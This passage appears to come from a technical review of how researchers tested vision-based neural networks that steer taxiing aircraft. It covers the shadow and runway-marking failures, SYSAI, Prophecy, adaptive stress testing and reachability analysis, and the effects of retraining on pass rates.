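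To test the idea, they wrote a new scenario program that kept the sky clear and the aircraft's starting position fixed, so only the time of day varied. They chose the times by Halton sampling and ran the experiment once with X-Plane's shadow rendering on and once with it off.

With shadows on, the score fluctuated strongly through the afternoon as the shadow crossed the image. With shadows off, the fluctuations disappeared.

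The test with the shadows switched off gives much better evidence than the plots. In the original data, the hour, the height of the sun, the color of the light and the position of the shadow all changed together, so any of them might have been responsible. The test changed only the last of these. If the color of the afternoon light had caused the fluctuations, for example, they would have remained. Researchers at NASA and Boeing also saw success drop sharply after 1 pm, which *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* attributes to the shadow of the wing.

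These hours are specific to the test site, because a shadow's position in the image depends on the date, the latitude and the direction of the runway, none of which the scenario program varied. An aircraft taxiing the other way would have its shadow in view at different times.

The experiment does not show why shadows mislead the network. A shadow on a bright runway leaves most of the markings visible, and a human pilot would have no trouble with it. Torfah and colleagues suggest that the network may not have been trained on images from these times and weather conditions. That seems likely, but switching off shadows in the simulator can't confirm it. Confirming it would require examining the training images or comparing the network with one trained on images that include shadows.

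### How much of the failure rate these causes explain

Fremont and colleagues do not say how many of the 45% of runs that failed were due to each cause, but the scenario program's probabilities limit how many each could explain. The team gives no exact hour for the end of "early morning", so the table assumes 9 am, which is a generous cutoff.

| Group of runs | Share of all runs | Cause given | Evidence for the cause |
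|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning, 6 to 9 am | 25% | Dim light | Inferred from plots by time and cloud type |
| Starts at 1,350 to 1,500 m | 7.5% | Hidden runway markings | Inferred from a plot, the airport map and images |
| Clear afternoons, noon to 6 pm | 5.6% | The aircraft's shadow | Tested by switching shadows off |

Allowing for overlap, the three groups contain 36% of all runs. Even if every one of those runs had failed, 9 of the 45 percentage points would be left over, a fifth of all the failures. The true remainder is probably larger, because the network did not fail throughout every clear afternoon. (Some of it may still be due to shadows, since thin or scattered clouds let a good deal of sunlight through.)

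Shadows are the cause with the strongest evidence, but they affect the fewest runs. The shadow finding demonstrates the method well, but fixing only the failures on clear afternoons would have raised the pass rate from 55% to 61% at most.

Fremont and colleagues also found failures at favorable times of day and places on the runway. They attribute these to several other factors, including starting at an extreme angle or far from the centerline, but the body of their paper gives no figures for either.

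A bad start could cause a failure in at least two ways. First, the camera image could lead the network to make poor estimates. For the network in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, estimates were unusually poor when the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and facing away from the centerline, where the camera image shows less of the runway. Second, an aircraft that starts badly may need nearly all of its 10 seconds to reach the centerline, so even a small mistake will make it miss the deadline.

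### Was the network at fault, or the controller?

The controller might also be unable to recover from a bad start, even if the network makes no mistakes. The Stanford version of the system shows that this is a real possibility.

Even a perfect network would fail the test from some starting positions that the scenario program allows. Under Stanford's steering law and equations of motion, with the controller always given the true CTE and HE, an aircraft that starts 8 m from the centerline and parallel to it is still 1.7 m away after 10 seconds, so it just misses the 10-second requirement. If it starts 8 m from the line and pointing 30° away from it, it first swings out to about 10.5 m and is still 3.8 m from the line after 10 seconds.

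*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* uses the same steering law and reaches a similar result on a larger scale. It computes every starting state from which the aircraft would get 10 m or more from the line. Some of these states remained when perfect estimates replaced the network's.

To check Boeing's controller, Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples they had found, replacing the network's estimates with the true CTE and HE from the simulator. The aircraft met the 10-second requirement every time, so the researchers concluded that the network's wrong estimates had caused all of the failures.

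(Boeing's controller must therefore steer more sharply than Stanford's, or the aircraft must have been moving faster, since the counterexamples almost certainly included starts far from the line.)

Like the shadow experiment, this one changes only one part of the system. In every test the team repeated, correct estimates alone turned a failure into a pass. Better estimates would therefore fix these failures without any change to the controller, which is a good reason to work on the network first.

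A more cautious controller might have prevented some of the failures, since each required both a wrong estimate and a controller that acted on it. A controller that averaged the last few estimates could reduce the effect of a brief error as the shadow crossed an awkward part of the picture. One that held its course whenever the estimates suddenly jumped might roll straight through the intersection and find the centerline again on the other side. Neither would help much in the early morning if the estimates were wrong for the whole run. The team reports no experiments with other controllers, so it is unknown how many of the 1,800 failures a better one could have avoided.

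The test also doesn't measure how much error in the estimates Boeing's controller can tolerate before the aircraft drifts more than 1.5 m from the centerline. That number would be useful to engineers because no aircraft will have perfect estimates. Adding known errors to the true values and increasing them until runs began to fail would have measured it.

The team also replaced both estimates at once, so the result doesn't show whether the CTE or the HE estimate was wrong. Either could have made the aircraft leave the centerline, because with Stanford's gains a 1 m error in the CTE changes the steering as much as a 1.7° error in the HE. Replacing one estimate at a time would have separated their effects, and might have shown that the shadow and the intersection cause different errors in the network's estimates.

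## What other analyses of the taxiing networks found

Several other teams searched for failures in taxiing networks, using different methods and mostly different networks. Most of these studies found that missing or misleading painted markings were a cause. The results on shadows conflict. The wing's shadow badly affected the ACT network tested by a NASA team, but shadows made little difference to a small network from Stanford.

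Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used SYSAI, a tool that learns to predict which runs will fail. They also worked with Kadron on Prophecy, which extracts rules from the network's internal activity. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer searched for image disturbances that push the aircraft off the taxiway. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal of the University of Southern California computed the starting states that lead to failure. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended that work to more times of day, weather conditions and runways.

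All of them used images from X-Plane, but they disagreed widely about what counts as a failure:

| Work | Network | Conditions | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | ACT | Full-length runs; varied start, hour, camera settings and dirt on the lens | More than 40 feet (12.2 m) from the centerline |
| Kadron and colleagues | ACT, 24 layers | 13,885 stored images, no steering | CTE estimate wrong by more than 1 m, or HE by more than 5° |
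| Julian and colleagues | Stanford's small network | 200 m of runway; small changes to each image | More than 10 m from the centerline |
| Chakraborty and Bansal | Stanford's small network | 150 m of the same runway, morning and night | 10 m or more from the centerline |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Stanford's small network | Morning, evening and night, clear and overcast, five runways | Leaving the runway (10 m on the runway they discuss in detail) |

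### SYSAI: learning which runs will fail

A full run down the runway takes about three minutes to simulate, according to He and Schumann. A random sample of 4,000 runs, the number simulated in 2020, would take more than eight days, so SYSAI is designed to get as much information as possible from each run.

SYSAI does this with regression trees. A tree divides the test conditions into regions using simple questions, such as whether the aircraft starts more than 2 m to the right of the line, and fits a simple formula in each region. SYSAI keeps many trees at once, and its prediction is uncertain where theirs differ. After each run, it updates the trees and uses them to pick the next test, favoring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs.

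Suppose the limit is 12 m, and the trees predict that the aircraft will stray at most 4 m from one start, 12 m from a second and 25 m from a third. SYSAI would tend to test the second, where the result would help most to locate the boundary, and so it produces a map of safe and unsafe conditions. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampling would move toward the third, where a failure is almost certain, so it produces many failures.

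The 40-foot limit is about eight times Boeing's 1.5 m. He et al. compared it with stricter and looser limits at 9 am in clear weather, varying only the starting position and heading. The 40-foot limit split the runs about evenly between successes and failures, so it showed most clearly which starts were risky. Runs that started left of the centerline succeeded much more often than runs that started right of it. The reachability studies found the same difference and traced it to the camera on the right wing.

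At the 30-foot limit, almost every run failed in good light and clear weather. The aircraft strayed more than 9 m from the centerline in those runs, so they would also have failed Boeing's strict requirement. At the 40-foot limit, an aircraft could leave the pavement and still pass on a runway whose edge is 10 m from the centerline, as in the Stanford tests, so a high success rate from SYSAI doesn't mean that the aircraft tracked the line well.

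### ACT at different hours and with a faulty camera

With the 40-foot limit and a clear sky, He and colleagues found a high success rate from about 9 am to 1 pm. The rate was lower in the early morning, when the images are darker, and dropped sharply after 1 pm, when the wing's shadow reaches the runway. He and Schumann later reported that the drop came after 2 pm and that the network's training images all came from 9 am.

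The network's performance improved from 9 am toward noon, so it handled brighter light than it had trained on. Its afternoon problems must therefore have had a more specific cause than the change in hour. The NASA team attributed them to the shadow after looking at the images. The 2020 experiment with shadows switched off is better evidence for this explanation.

The two results are not fully independent, though, because ACT and TaxiNet probably come from the same Boeing project. If their training images had the same gaps, the networks would tend to fail at the same times of day.

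In another experiment, the aircraft always started from the same position and heading, and He and colleagues changed only the brightness and contrast of the camera image. The network processed 1,500 consecutive images in each run. In successful runs the aircraft finished near the far end of the runway, close to the centerline. In most of the others it veered left and ended up in the grass. (One of the recorded failures was at the very beginning of the runway, where the engine had run out of fuel and the aircraft never moved. Somebody has to look at the failures that an automatic search reports.)

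The team concluded that ACT is very sensitive to both settings. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues blamed dim light for the early-morning failures without testing brightness separately. The new result partly fills that gap, because changing the image settings alone was enough to make the aircraft leave the runway. However, He and colleagues emphasize overexposed images, while the early-morning images are too dark.

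They also simulated dirt or an insect on the lens by placing a black square, 10 pixels wide, on the image. If the image had the usual 360 by 200 pixels, the square covered about 0.14% of it. The square had little effect in most places, but it greatly worsened the tracking when it was near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel. The team suspects that the network uses the area near the wheel to find the centerline.

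He and Schumann repeated the dirt test on two networks. The one with better overall performance had several critical spots, while the weaker one was less sensitive to dirt. Comparing the networks only by overall performance would therefore have missed a reason to prefer the weaker one in some conditions. *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components* (He and Schumann, 2022) describes how the NASA team uses such results to set the limits for a runtime monitor.

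### Prophecy: rules from inside the network

Prophecy uses the values of the network's neurons, whereas SYSAI and VerifAI treat the network as a black box. Kadron and colleagues ran 13,885 images through the 24-layer ACT network and recorded which neurons in the dense layers near the output were on (had a value above zero) for each image. They also labeled each image by whether the network's estimates were accurate, meaning within 1 m for the CTE and 5° for the HE.

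Prophecy then learns a decision tree that predicts the label from the on/off values. Each path through the tree is a rule. One rule is that if five particular neurons in the first dense layer are all off, the CTE estimate is within 1 m of the truth. This rule covered 1,792 of the images, about one in eight. The team extracted 396 rules for accurate estimates and 418 for inaccurate ones, each covering at least 10 images.

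An engineer can't tell what a rule about neuron 53 means, so Kadron and colleagues next looked for the parts of the image that influence the neurons in a rule. They adapted GradCAM++, a technique that highlights the pixels with the most influence on a network's output. Applying it directly to the CTE estimate explained little because it highlighted most of the image. For the neurons in the example rule, it highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centerline, where a person would look to judge the sideways distance.

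This fits with the dirt experiment, which found a sensitive area near the front wheel, even though the two methods are very different. The dirt experiment covers part of the image and records where the aircraft goes, while this analysis traces influence backward through the network without moving an aircraft.

To avoid relying on quirks of single images, the team averaged the highlights over sequences of consecutive images that satisfied the same rule. The longest sequence for accurate CTE estimates had 236 images. The team also describes two sequences for a rule about inaccurate estimates. In one, a blue line on the ground was highlighted and probably interfered with the estimate. In the other, nothing was highlighted, which suggests that the network had found no usable feature.

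The blue line probably worsened the estimate, but the team did not remove it and check whether the estimate improved. The highlighting shows only that some pixels influenced the neurons.

On 2,777 new images, the best rules for accurate estimates were very precise, and the best rules for inaccurate estimates were right more than 70% of the time. The rules for inaccurate estimates could still raise many false alarms, which matters because Păsăreanu and colleagues later used rules of this kind to catch bad estimates during a run.

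Kadron and colleagues wanted proofs as well as statistics, but the verification program Marabou could not handle the large network's type of neuron, so they used Stanford's small network instead. For each sequence of similar images, they recorded the darkest and brightest value of each pixel. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the network's CTE estimate would be at most 10 m for every image that stayed within those ranges and satisfied the rule. The proof succeeded for 33 of the 111 sequences that had at least five images.

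These proofs do not show that the network's estimates are accurate. An estimate of 2 m satisfies the property even if the aircraft is 9 m from the line. The team could not require accuracy in the property, because most images within the pixel ranges did not come from a camera and so have no true position to compare with the estimate.

### Adaptive stress testing: the likeliest way to fail

Stanford's small network did very well in ordinary tests. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations on runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, 100 in each of four cloud conditions, between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centerline, with a heading up to 20° off the runway's direction. After 20 seconds, it was 0.29 m from the centerline on average and never more than about 1 m away.

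The team then tested how much the images would have to change before the aircraft got more than 10 m from the line. They used adaptive stress testing, which relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a high reward. Here the program chooses how to disturb the images, and it earns the highest reward for making the aircraft fail through the most likely sequence of disturbances.

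The program chooses only the size of the disturbance, δ, and the direction in which to push the steering, because searching over every pixel would be hopeless even for a 128-pixel image. Marabou then finds the pattern of pixel changes, none larger than δ, that moves the network's output furthest in that direction. The controller steers on the altered image, X-Plane moves the aircraft, and a second later the program chooses again.

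The team assumed that small disturbances are likelier than large ones, following a normal distribution around zero. The score of a sequence is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a likelier failure. When every disturbance had the maximum size, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the search gave these results:

| Size of each disturbance | Images until failure | Score |
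|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | No failure found | |
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |

The short, violent failure is the most likely one in the table, but only relative to the others. The scores are based on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a disturbance of 0.04 is four standard deviations from zero. A disturbance at least that large should occur about once in 16,000 images, and this failure needs 11 in a row. The score also accounts only for the disturbance's size, while Marabou picks the worst possible pattern of that size. The method can therefore be used to rank failures, but not to estimate how often they would happen.

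Random disturbances were much less dangerous than Marabou's. At each step the team tried 5,000 random patterns with a maximum size of 0.035 and used the most harmful one, and the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the line. Marabou's patterns of the same size made it leave the taxiway. Pushing the aircraft constantly in one direction was not enough to do this. According to the search results, the patterns had to turn it right first and then sharply left.

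The failures also had a cause engineers can understand. The search darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges and steered the aircraft across the centerline in a gap between two painted dashes. To check whether the gap mattered, Julian and colleagues replayed the learned strategy from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it crossed elsewhere.

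The result is useful even to someone who doubts that such precise, artificial disturbances would ever occur, because every dashed centerline has gaps.

### Reachability: every start that ends in failure

The methods described so far sample the possible runs. Reachability analysis is meant to classify all of them by computing every starting state from which the aircraft will leave the runway. A state consists of the CTE, the HE and the distance along the runway.

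Chakraborty and Bansal used a small network and steering law that Katz and colleagues had also analyzed. They gave each state x a value:

V(x) = smallest value of (10 − |CTE|) during a run that starts at x

If V is zero or negative, the aircraft gets at least 10 m from the line at some point and the state is unsafe. V is calculated in the same way as the robustness score for the strict requirement, with 10 m in place of 1.5 m.

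The advantage comes from not having to simulate each run. The hour and weather are fixed, so a given state always produces the same image and therefore the same steering command. Chakraborty and Bansal laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states over a 150 m stretch of runway, rendered one image for each, and recorded the command. After that they no longer needed the camera or the network. The value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state, so once the computer has found that a state is unsafe, it can mark every state that leads there as unsafe too.

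The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a separate run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

The computed set bulged unexpectedly for aircraft that started on the right side of the runway, about 110 m along. The team simulated a run from there and found that the network was mistaking a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline. When they covered the marking in the image, as described earlier, the aircraft taxied successfully.

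The aircraft also succeeded from that start at 9 pm, because the marking was too dark to see. To confirm this, Chakraborty and Bansal pasted the morning version of the marking into the night image and varied only its brightness. The error in the CTE estimate grew as the marking got brighter.

Darkness did not always help. When the aircraft started near the left edge, 190 m along the runway, it succeeded in the morning but failed at night because the centerline itself was hard to see. Whether the network does better by day or by night therefore depends on which markings are in view, and averaging over the whole runway would partly cancel the two effects.

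The team argues that random testing struggles to find failures like the one at the side marking, because it needed 145 simulations on average to find one. Those simulations covered only a short stretch of runway. If the marking were the only one of its kind on a 2,000 m runway, random tests over the full length would find such a failure about once in 1,900 runs. A search of 4,000 runs, as in 2020, would then contain about two, which would probably go unnoticed among 1,800 other failures.

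### Why shadows and clouds mattered less to the small network

In the 2024 extension, Chakraborty and colleagues added evening and overcast skies. A grid with two more dimensions requires much more computation, so they trained a neural network to approximate V. On the Grant County runway, the unsafe set in the evening was similar to the one in the morning, although the aircraft's shadow was clearly visible in the images. Clouds also made little difference to the unsafe set.

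This seems to contradict the results for TaxiNet and ACT. Different failure thresholds may explain this. If a shadow pulled the aircraft 3 m off the line, the aircraft would fail Boeing's requirement, but the 10 m unsafe set would not change. The analysis also covered only the next 10 seconds and a single evening setting, while the 2020 scores rose and fell as the shadow moved through the afternoon.

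But the threshold probably isn't the whole explanation. In Stanford's 400 ordinary tests, which included early afternoons, the small network would have met even the 1.5 m limit at 20 seconds. If shadows affected it as badly as they affected ACT, it should have exceeded that limit in some of those runs.

The small network's image preprocessing is a better explanation. It uses only the brightest pixels in each block, so a block containing both white paint and shadow still looks bright. Julian and colleagues also shifted every image to the same average brightness to help with changes in lighting. Chakraborty and colleagues give a similar reason for the small effect of clouds: the reduced images look almost the same with or without them.

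If this is right, sensitivity to shadows depends on the network and its training, and engineers can remove much of it. But the same preparation doesn't help with misleading paint and may make that problem worse, because it is designed to preserve whatever is bright.

### What the methods agree on, and what they can miss

The agreement about markings is harder to dismiss because it covers both large and small networks. At the runway intersection in 2020, the lines were missing. In the stress tests, the aircraft left the taxiway by crossing at a gap between dashes. The reachability analysis found a marking in the wrong place and a centerline too dark to see, and Prophecy's examples include a distracting blue line and a scene with no usable feature. All of these networks estimate position from a single image, so they cannot use earlier images when the lines in the current one are missing or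 misleading.

The tire mark that Fremont and colleagues tried had a negligible effect, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the dirt experiment. Dirt also had little effect in most places, and it stays at the same spot in every image, while the aircraft rolls past a mark on the ground.

Any of the later studies could have missed the 2020 intersection problem. The stress tests and the main reachability analysis covered 200 m of runway or less, and they could not have found the problem if that stretch had no intersection.

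SYSAI covers full-length runs, but its trees rely on similar conditions mostly giving similar results. It could miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by safe runs, like the one at the side marking, particularly because it concentrates its tests on boundaries it has already found.

Like any test on single images, Prophecy can miss a small, consistent error. Estimates that are always 0.9 m too far left each count as accurate, even though they would keep the aircraft almost a meter from the line.

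Adaptive stress testing finds one way the controller can fail but does not identify the others. Like any falsification method, it also cannot prove that no failures exist when it finds none, as happened at a disturbance size of 0.027.

Reachability analysis comes closest to covering every starting state, but only for a scene that stays fixed. It does not account for a cloud that passes during the run or for disturbances that change from one image to the next. Its grid points were also 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it, so it would miss a failure that occurs only between them.

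## How retraining changed the failure rates

Fremont and colleagues found that every failure they rechecked came from the network's wrong estimates, so they left the controller unchanged and trained new versions of the network. The pass rate rose from 55% to between 82% and 86%, and the runway departure rate fell from 9.1% to as little as 0.5%. Most of the gain in the pass rate came from the simplest step, training on images that covered the full range of test conditions. Adding images of known trouble spots had mixed results, and one attempt made the network much worse.

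### One image per sampled condition

The team generated the new training images with the same scenario program it had used for the tests. For each image, the program sampled a time, weather, a position and a heading. The team captured only one picture from the wing camera each time, so the aircraft didn't have to move. X-Plane provides the exact CTE and HE for any position, so nobody had to label the pictures by hand.

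The team made a training set, from which the network learns, and a validation set, which developers use to check progress on images the network hasn't trained on. Both sets were the same size as the original network's, and the team kept the original training settings. More images or longer training therefore can't explain why the new networks did better than the original.

Fremont and colleagues don't publish the size of these sets. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), Byun, Sharma and colleagues used 40,000 images to train two networks, both supplied by their industry partner, for the same task. One has about 4.5 million adjustable parameters, with five convolutional stages and four dense layers, and resembles the 24-layer network that Kadron and colleagues analyzed. The other is a compact design based on MobileNetV2, with about 2.4 million parameters. It is probably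 the network that Asaadi and colleagues describe as having around 100 layers, which would explain one of the discrepancies between accounts of TaxiNet.

Sampling conditions independently gives much more variety than recording a drive, where each picture is almost the same as the one before. It also adds training images taken 7 m from the centerline with the nose pointing the wrong way, a view that an aircraft may get after an early mistake. But no training image was taken more than 8 m from the centerline, so an aircraft that drifts farther than that again gives the network views unlike those it was trained on.

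### The rates before and after

The team tested the new networks the same way as the original, on random runs from the scenario program and with the 10-second requirement. The last column is the difference between the failure rate and the departure rate.

| Network | Training images | Pass rate | Runway departure rate | Failed but stayed on the runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's training settings | 55% | 9.1% | About 36% |
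| Generic | Random samples from the scenario program | 82% | 3.9% | About 14% |
| Halton | Halton samples from the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% | About 16% |
| Specialized | Extra weight on two stretches of runway | 86% | 0.5% | About 14% |

The improvement over the original network is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the differences between the new networks could be. Fremont and colleagues tested the generic network on about 4,000 runs. If they tested the others on as many, chance alone could produce a gap of about 1.7 percentage points between two pass rates near 82%. The results therefore show no clear difference in pass rate between the generic and Halton networks, but the 3-point gap between the Halton and specialized networks is probably real.

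The departure rates of 0.6% and 0.5% correspond to about 24 and 20 runs. Repeating the tests with different random draws could easily reverse the order, so there is no good evidence that the specialized network leaves the runway less often than the Halton network.

The generic network had about 156 departures from the pavement, compared with about 24 for the Halton network. Their pass rates were nearly equal, so the Halton network mostly replaced departures with milder failures, in which the aircraft strayed from the centerline but stayed on the pavement. The pass rate doesn't reflect this valuable improvement.

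### Did Halton sampling cause the drop in departures?

It is tempting to credit the more even spread of the images, but this explanation has trouble with the numbers. Take a training set of 40,000 images. Random sampling would put about 3,000 of them in the worst stretch of runway, between 1,350 and 1,500 m, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 100. Halton sampling would give almost exactly 3,000. Both networks would have had practically the same number of pictures of the intersection, and a difference of 3% in that number seems unlikely to cut departures by a factor of six. (Halton sampling also spreads combinations of conditions more evenly, which might matter more than the count at any one place.)

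Chance in training is another possible explanation. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order, so two networks trained on identical data differ somewhat. The difference could be large at the intersection, where the image contains little information about the aircraft's position. When the lines disappear, one network might output "straight ahead" and another "3 m to the left".

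Fremont and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so each row of the table describes one trained network. Running 4,000 tests measures that network accurately but doesn't show how well another network trained the same way would perform. This uncertainty affects the 15-fold reduction in departures reported for the Halton network, and it affects the smaller differences between the retrained versions even more. Training five networks of each kind and comparing the spread would help show whether these differences come from the training method or from chance variation between runs.

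### The hour and the clouds stopped mattering

After retraining, performance was consistent throughout the day, both overall and for each cloud type. The early-morning failures and the erratic performance on clear afternoons had disappeared.

This result helps explain why shadows caused errors in the original network, which the shadow experiment left open. The retrained networks were trained on images of runways at every hour, with and without shadows, and they worked despite the shadows. The runway paint in those images must therefore provide enough information, so the most likely explanation is a gap in the original training images. But the retraining changed the range of hours, weather and positions all at once, so it doesn't prove that the errors came from missing shadow images in particular.

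Retraining may have made performance slightly worse in the late morning, when almost every run with the original network had passed. A retrained network that passes 82% of runs at a steady rate through the day would probably fail slightly more often at that hour. The team doesn't give pass rates by hour, so this is only a guess from the description of the plots.

A more serious problem is that the training images and the tests came from the same scenario program. The individual conditions differed, so the networks could not pass by memorizing images, but the runway, simulator, season and ranges of weather and position were the same. The original network was probably trained on a different mix of conditions, in which case the tests favored the new networks.

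A network trained on one runway may learn to estimate the aircraft's position from a building or a patch of grass beside that runway. Tests on another runway, or on the same runway in another season, would have shown how much of the 27-point gain carries over.

The team wrote the scenario program before finding any counterexamples, and the generic network's images came straight from this program. So 27 of the 31 percentage points gained between the original and the specialized network required no knowledge of where the original failed. Falsification showed that the network needed retraining, and the analysis of the failures located the intersection, but an engineer who had simply collected varied images from the start would have achieved most of the improvement to 86%.

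### Extra images of the intersection

The Halton network still had trouble at the runway intersection, where the painted lines disappear from view. Its score plot also showed some difficulty near the start of the runway, which the team had not reported for the original network. Fremont and colleagues do not explain this difficulty, but one possible cause is the extra markings usually painted at runway ends, such as threshold stripes and a large number.

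To improve the network in both places, the team edited one part of the scenario program, the probabilities for distance along the runway. The total number of images stayed the same:

| Starting distance | Share in the generic set | Share in the specialized set | Number of images compared with the generic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% | 1.75 times as many |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% | A quarter as many |
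| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% | A quarter as many |

The stretch from 1,200 to 1,600 m includes the intersection, at about 1,450 m. The validation images still came from the generic program, so the team checked the network's progress on the ordinary mix of positions.

With the specialized network, the aircraft rarely left the runway near the intersection, but it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline there. Over the rest of the runway, the network did worse than the generic and Halton networks. Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets might be necessary. This is plausible given the table, which shows that 1,200 m of the 2,000 m runway had lost three quarters of its training images.

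The pass rate rose even though most runs at the intersection still failed. Only 7.5% of tests start between 1,350 and 1,500 m. Even if half of those now passed and none had before, they would add less than 4 points to the overall pass rate, and losses elsewhere would offset some of that gain. The extra images for the start of the runway probably helped as well. The team doesn't publish separate pass rates for each stretch, which would show where the improvement came from.

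The Halton network had already eliminated most of the departures from the pavement at the intersection. With the original network, at least half of the runs that started in that 150 m stretch left the pavement. With the Halton network, the figure would be only 8% even if all of its departures had started there. The specialized network's extra intersection images evidently reduced how far the aircraft strayed.

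### A search that found the same places

The team wrote the specialized program by hand after looking at plots. It also tried to obtain such a program automatically, with a cross-entropy search on the generic network. After about 1,200 runs, the distribution of starting distances looked like this:

| Starting distance | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 m | 10% | 5% |
| 1,200–1,400 m | 10% | 16% |
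| 1,400–1,600 m | 10% | 79% |
| Everywhere else | 70% | About 1% |

These are the places where the plots show the generic and Halton networks doing worst, so an engineer could have found them without the plots. That would be useful in a system with 30 conditions instead of six.

The percentages are not failure rates, however, because the search rarely samples places where the network fails less often. The generic network failed in 18% of its runs. If its worst stretch was the same 150 m as before, that stretch can account for at most 7.5 of those 18 percentage points. Some of the other failures may have started just before or after it, or near the start of the runway, but many probably started in places where the learned distribution puts almost no weight. A training set drawn from this distribution would contain hardly any of those failures.

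### When adding failures made the network worse

Fremont and colleagues trained all the networks in the main comparison on newly generated sets. They also tried keeping the trained network and its images and adding more images where it failed, which is closer to what an engineer might do in practice. In the conference version of the paper, they report only that this approach did no better than generating a larger training set from scratch. The numbers are in an appendix to the longer version.

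The team started with the generic network, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% using one of three kinds of image, and then trained the network for 20 more epochs (passes through the training images).

| Images added | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None (the generic network as it was) | 82% |
| More random images from the generic program | 85% |
| Images from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
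| Images from 1,350 to 1,550 m, around the intersection | 73% |

Retraining on the untargeted images helped most. Retraining on images from the learned failure distribution did not change the pass rate, and retraining on images of the intersection, the worst trouble spot, lowered it by 9 points. The appendix gives no runway departure rates, so the 73% network may have strayed more often but left the runway less often.

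The 85% pass rate is also close enough to the specialized network's 86% that chance could explain the difference. The network that reached 85% had more images and more training, so the comparison isn't even. Still, these results give little reason to think that targeting known weaknesses raises the pass rate more than collecting 20% more ordinary images.

Fremont and colleagues credit the larger training set for the rise to 85%. They don't report a version trained for another 20 epochs without new images, so some of the gain might have come from the extra training.

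The paper does not explain the drop to 73%. The added images may have shifted the training distribution too far, improving the network at the intersection but making it worse everywhere else, as seems to have happened with the specialized network. However, the makeup of the two training sets does not fit this explanation well. In the generic set, 10% of the images come from between 1,350 and 1,550 m. Adding 20 new images from that stretch to every 100 old ones raises the share to 30 in 120, or 25%. In the specialized set, half the images come from a 400 m stretch, and these 200 m are half of it, so the share is also 25%.

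Both networks learned from the same proportion of intersection images, but the specialized network passed 86% of its runs and the other passed 73%. The weaker network did worse even though its training set kept all of its images from the rest of the runway, while the specialized network's set had only a quarter as many images as the generic set for 400–1,200 m and 1,600–2,000 m.

The hidden markings might also be to blame. When no markings are visible, images taken 2 m left and 2 m right of the center may look much the same to the network, but they have different training labels. The network may then start relying on accidental details and become less able to use the markings.

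Hidden markings would fit the difference between the two targeted sets. About half of the images from 1,350–1,550 m were taken in the last 100 m before the middle of the crossing, where the gap lies straight ahead of the camera, compared with about a quarter of the images from the learned failure distribution. But the specialized set contained as large a share of these images as the set that gave 73%, so hidden markings can't be the whole explanation either.

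A third possible explanation is that a network of fixed size cannot handle the intersection without losing accuracy elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues list a more complex architecture among the things to try, but the same network structure reached 85% and 86% with other images, so 73% was not the limit of its capacity.

The 73% and 86% networks do differ in how the team trained them. The 73% network continued from one that had already learned the task, and its validation set included the extra intersection images. The 86% network, the specialized one, was a new model with an ordinary validation set. If the team used the validation set to choose which version of a network to keep, as developers often do, the extra images would have led them to favor versions that were good at the intersection and mediocre elsewhere. Or the 73% may have been the result of an unlucky training run. One network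 of each kind is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### The remaining 14%

Fremont and colleagues write that the retrained TaxiNet's 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". At least a quarter of those failures probably come from the intersection, since most runs starting there still strayed by several meters. The team doesn't analyze the rest.

The team went through the cycle of finding failures, diagnosing them and retraining only once. The paper lists repeating the cycle as future work, along with larger training sets, a more complex network and more automated error analysis. It is hard to predict whether a second cycle would have helped, because the generic retraining had a large, easily fixed gap to close, while a second round would have had to deal with the intersection, where attempts so far had been disappointing.

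More training images may not be the right remedy where a single image can't show the line's position. A second position sensor, or a controller that holds its course across the gap, might help more.

### Why the same idea had worked for a car detector

The poor results from adding failures are surprising because an earlier Berkeley team that also included Sanjit Seshia had succeeded with the same idea. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues retrained a network that finds cars in pictures of roads. Dreossi and colleagues' 2019 paper on VerifAI cited this work as showing that adding counterexamples to a training set is effective.

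The 2018 study used artificial pictures, made by pasting one to three cars onto a road scene and varying properties such as the cars' positions and the brightness. After training on 1,500 such pictures, the network had precision and recall above 98% on ordinary test pictures. (Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the network finds.) The team then searched for pictures that the network got wrong, added 750 of them to the training set and kept another 750 for testing.

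On a mixed test set of such difficult pictures, the results were as follows:

| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 76% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of old pictures | 70% | 81% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77% | 88% |
| Counterexamples from Halton sampling | 80% | 88% |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 78% | 79% |

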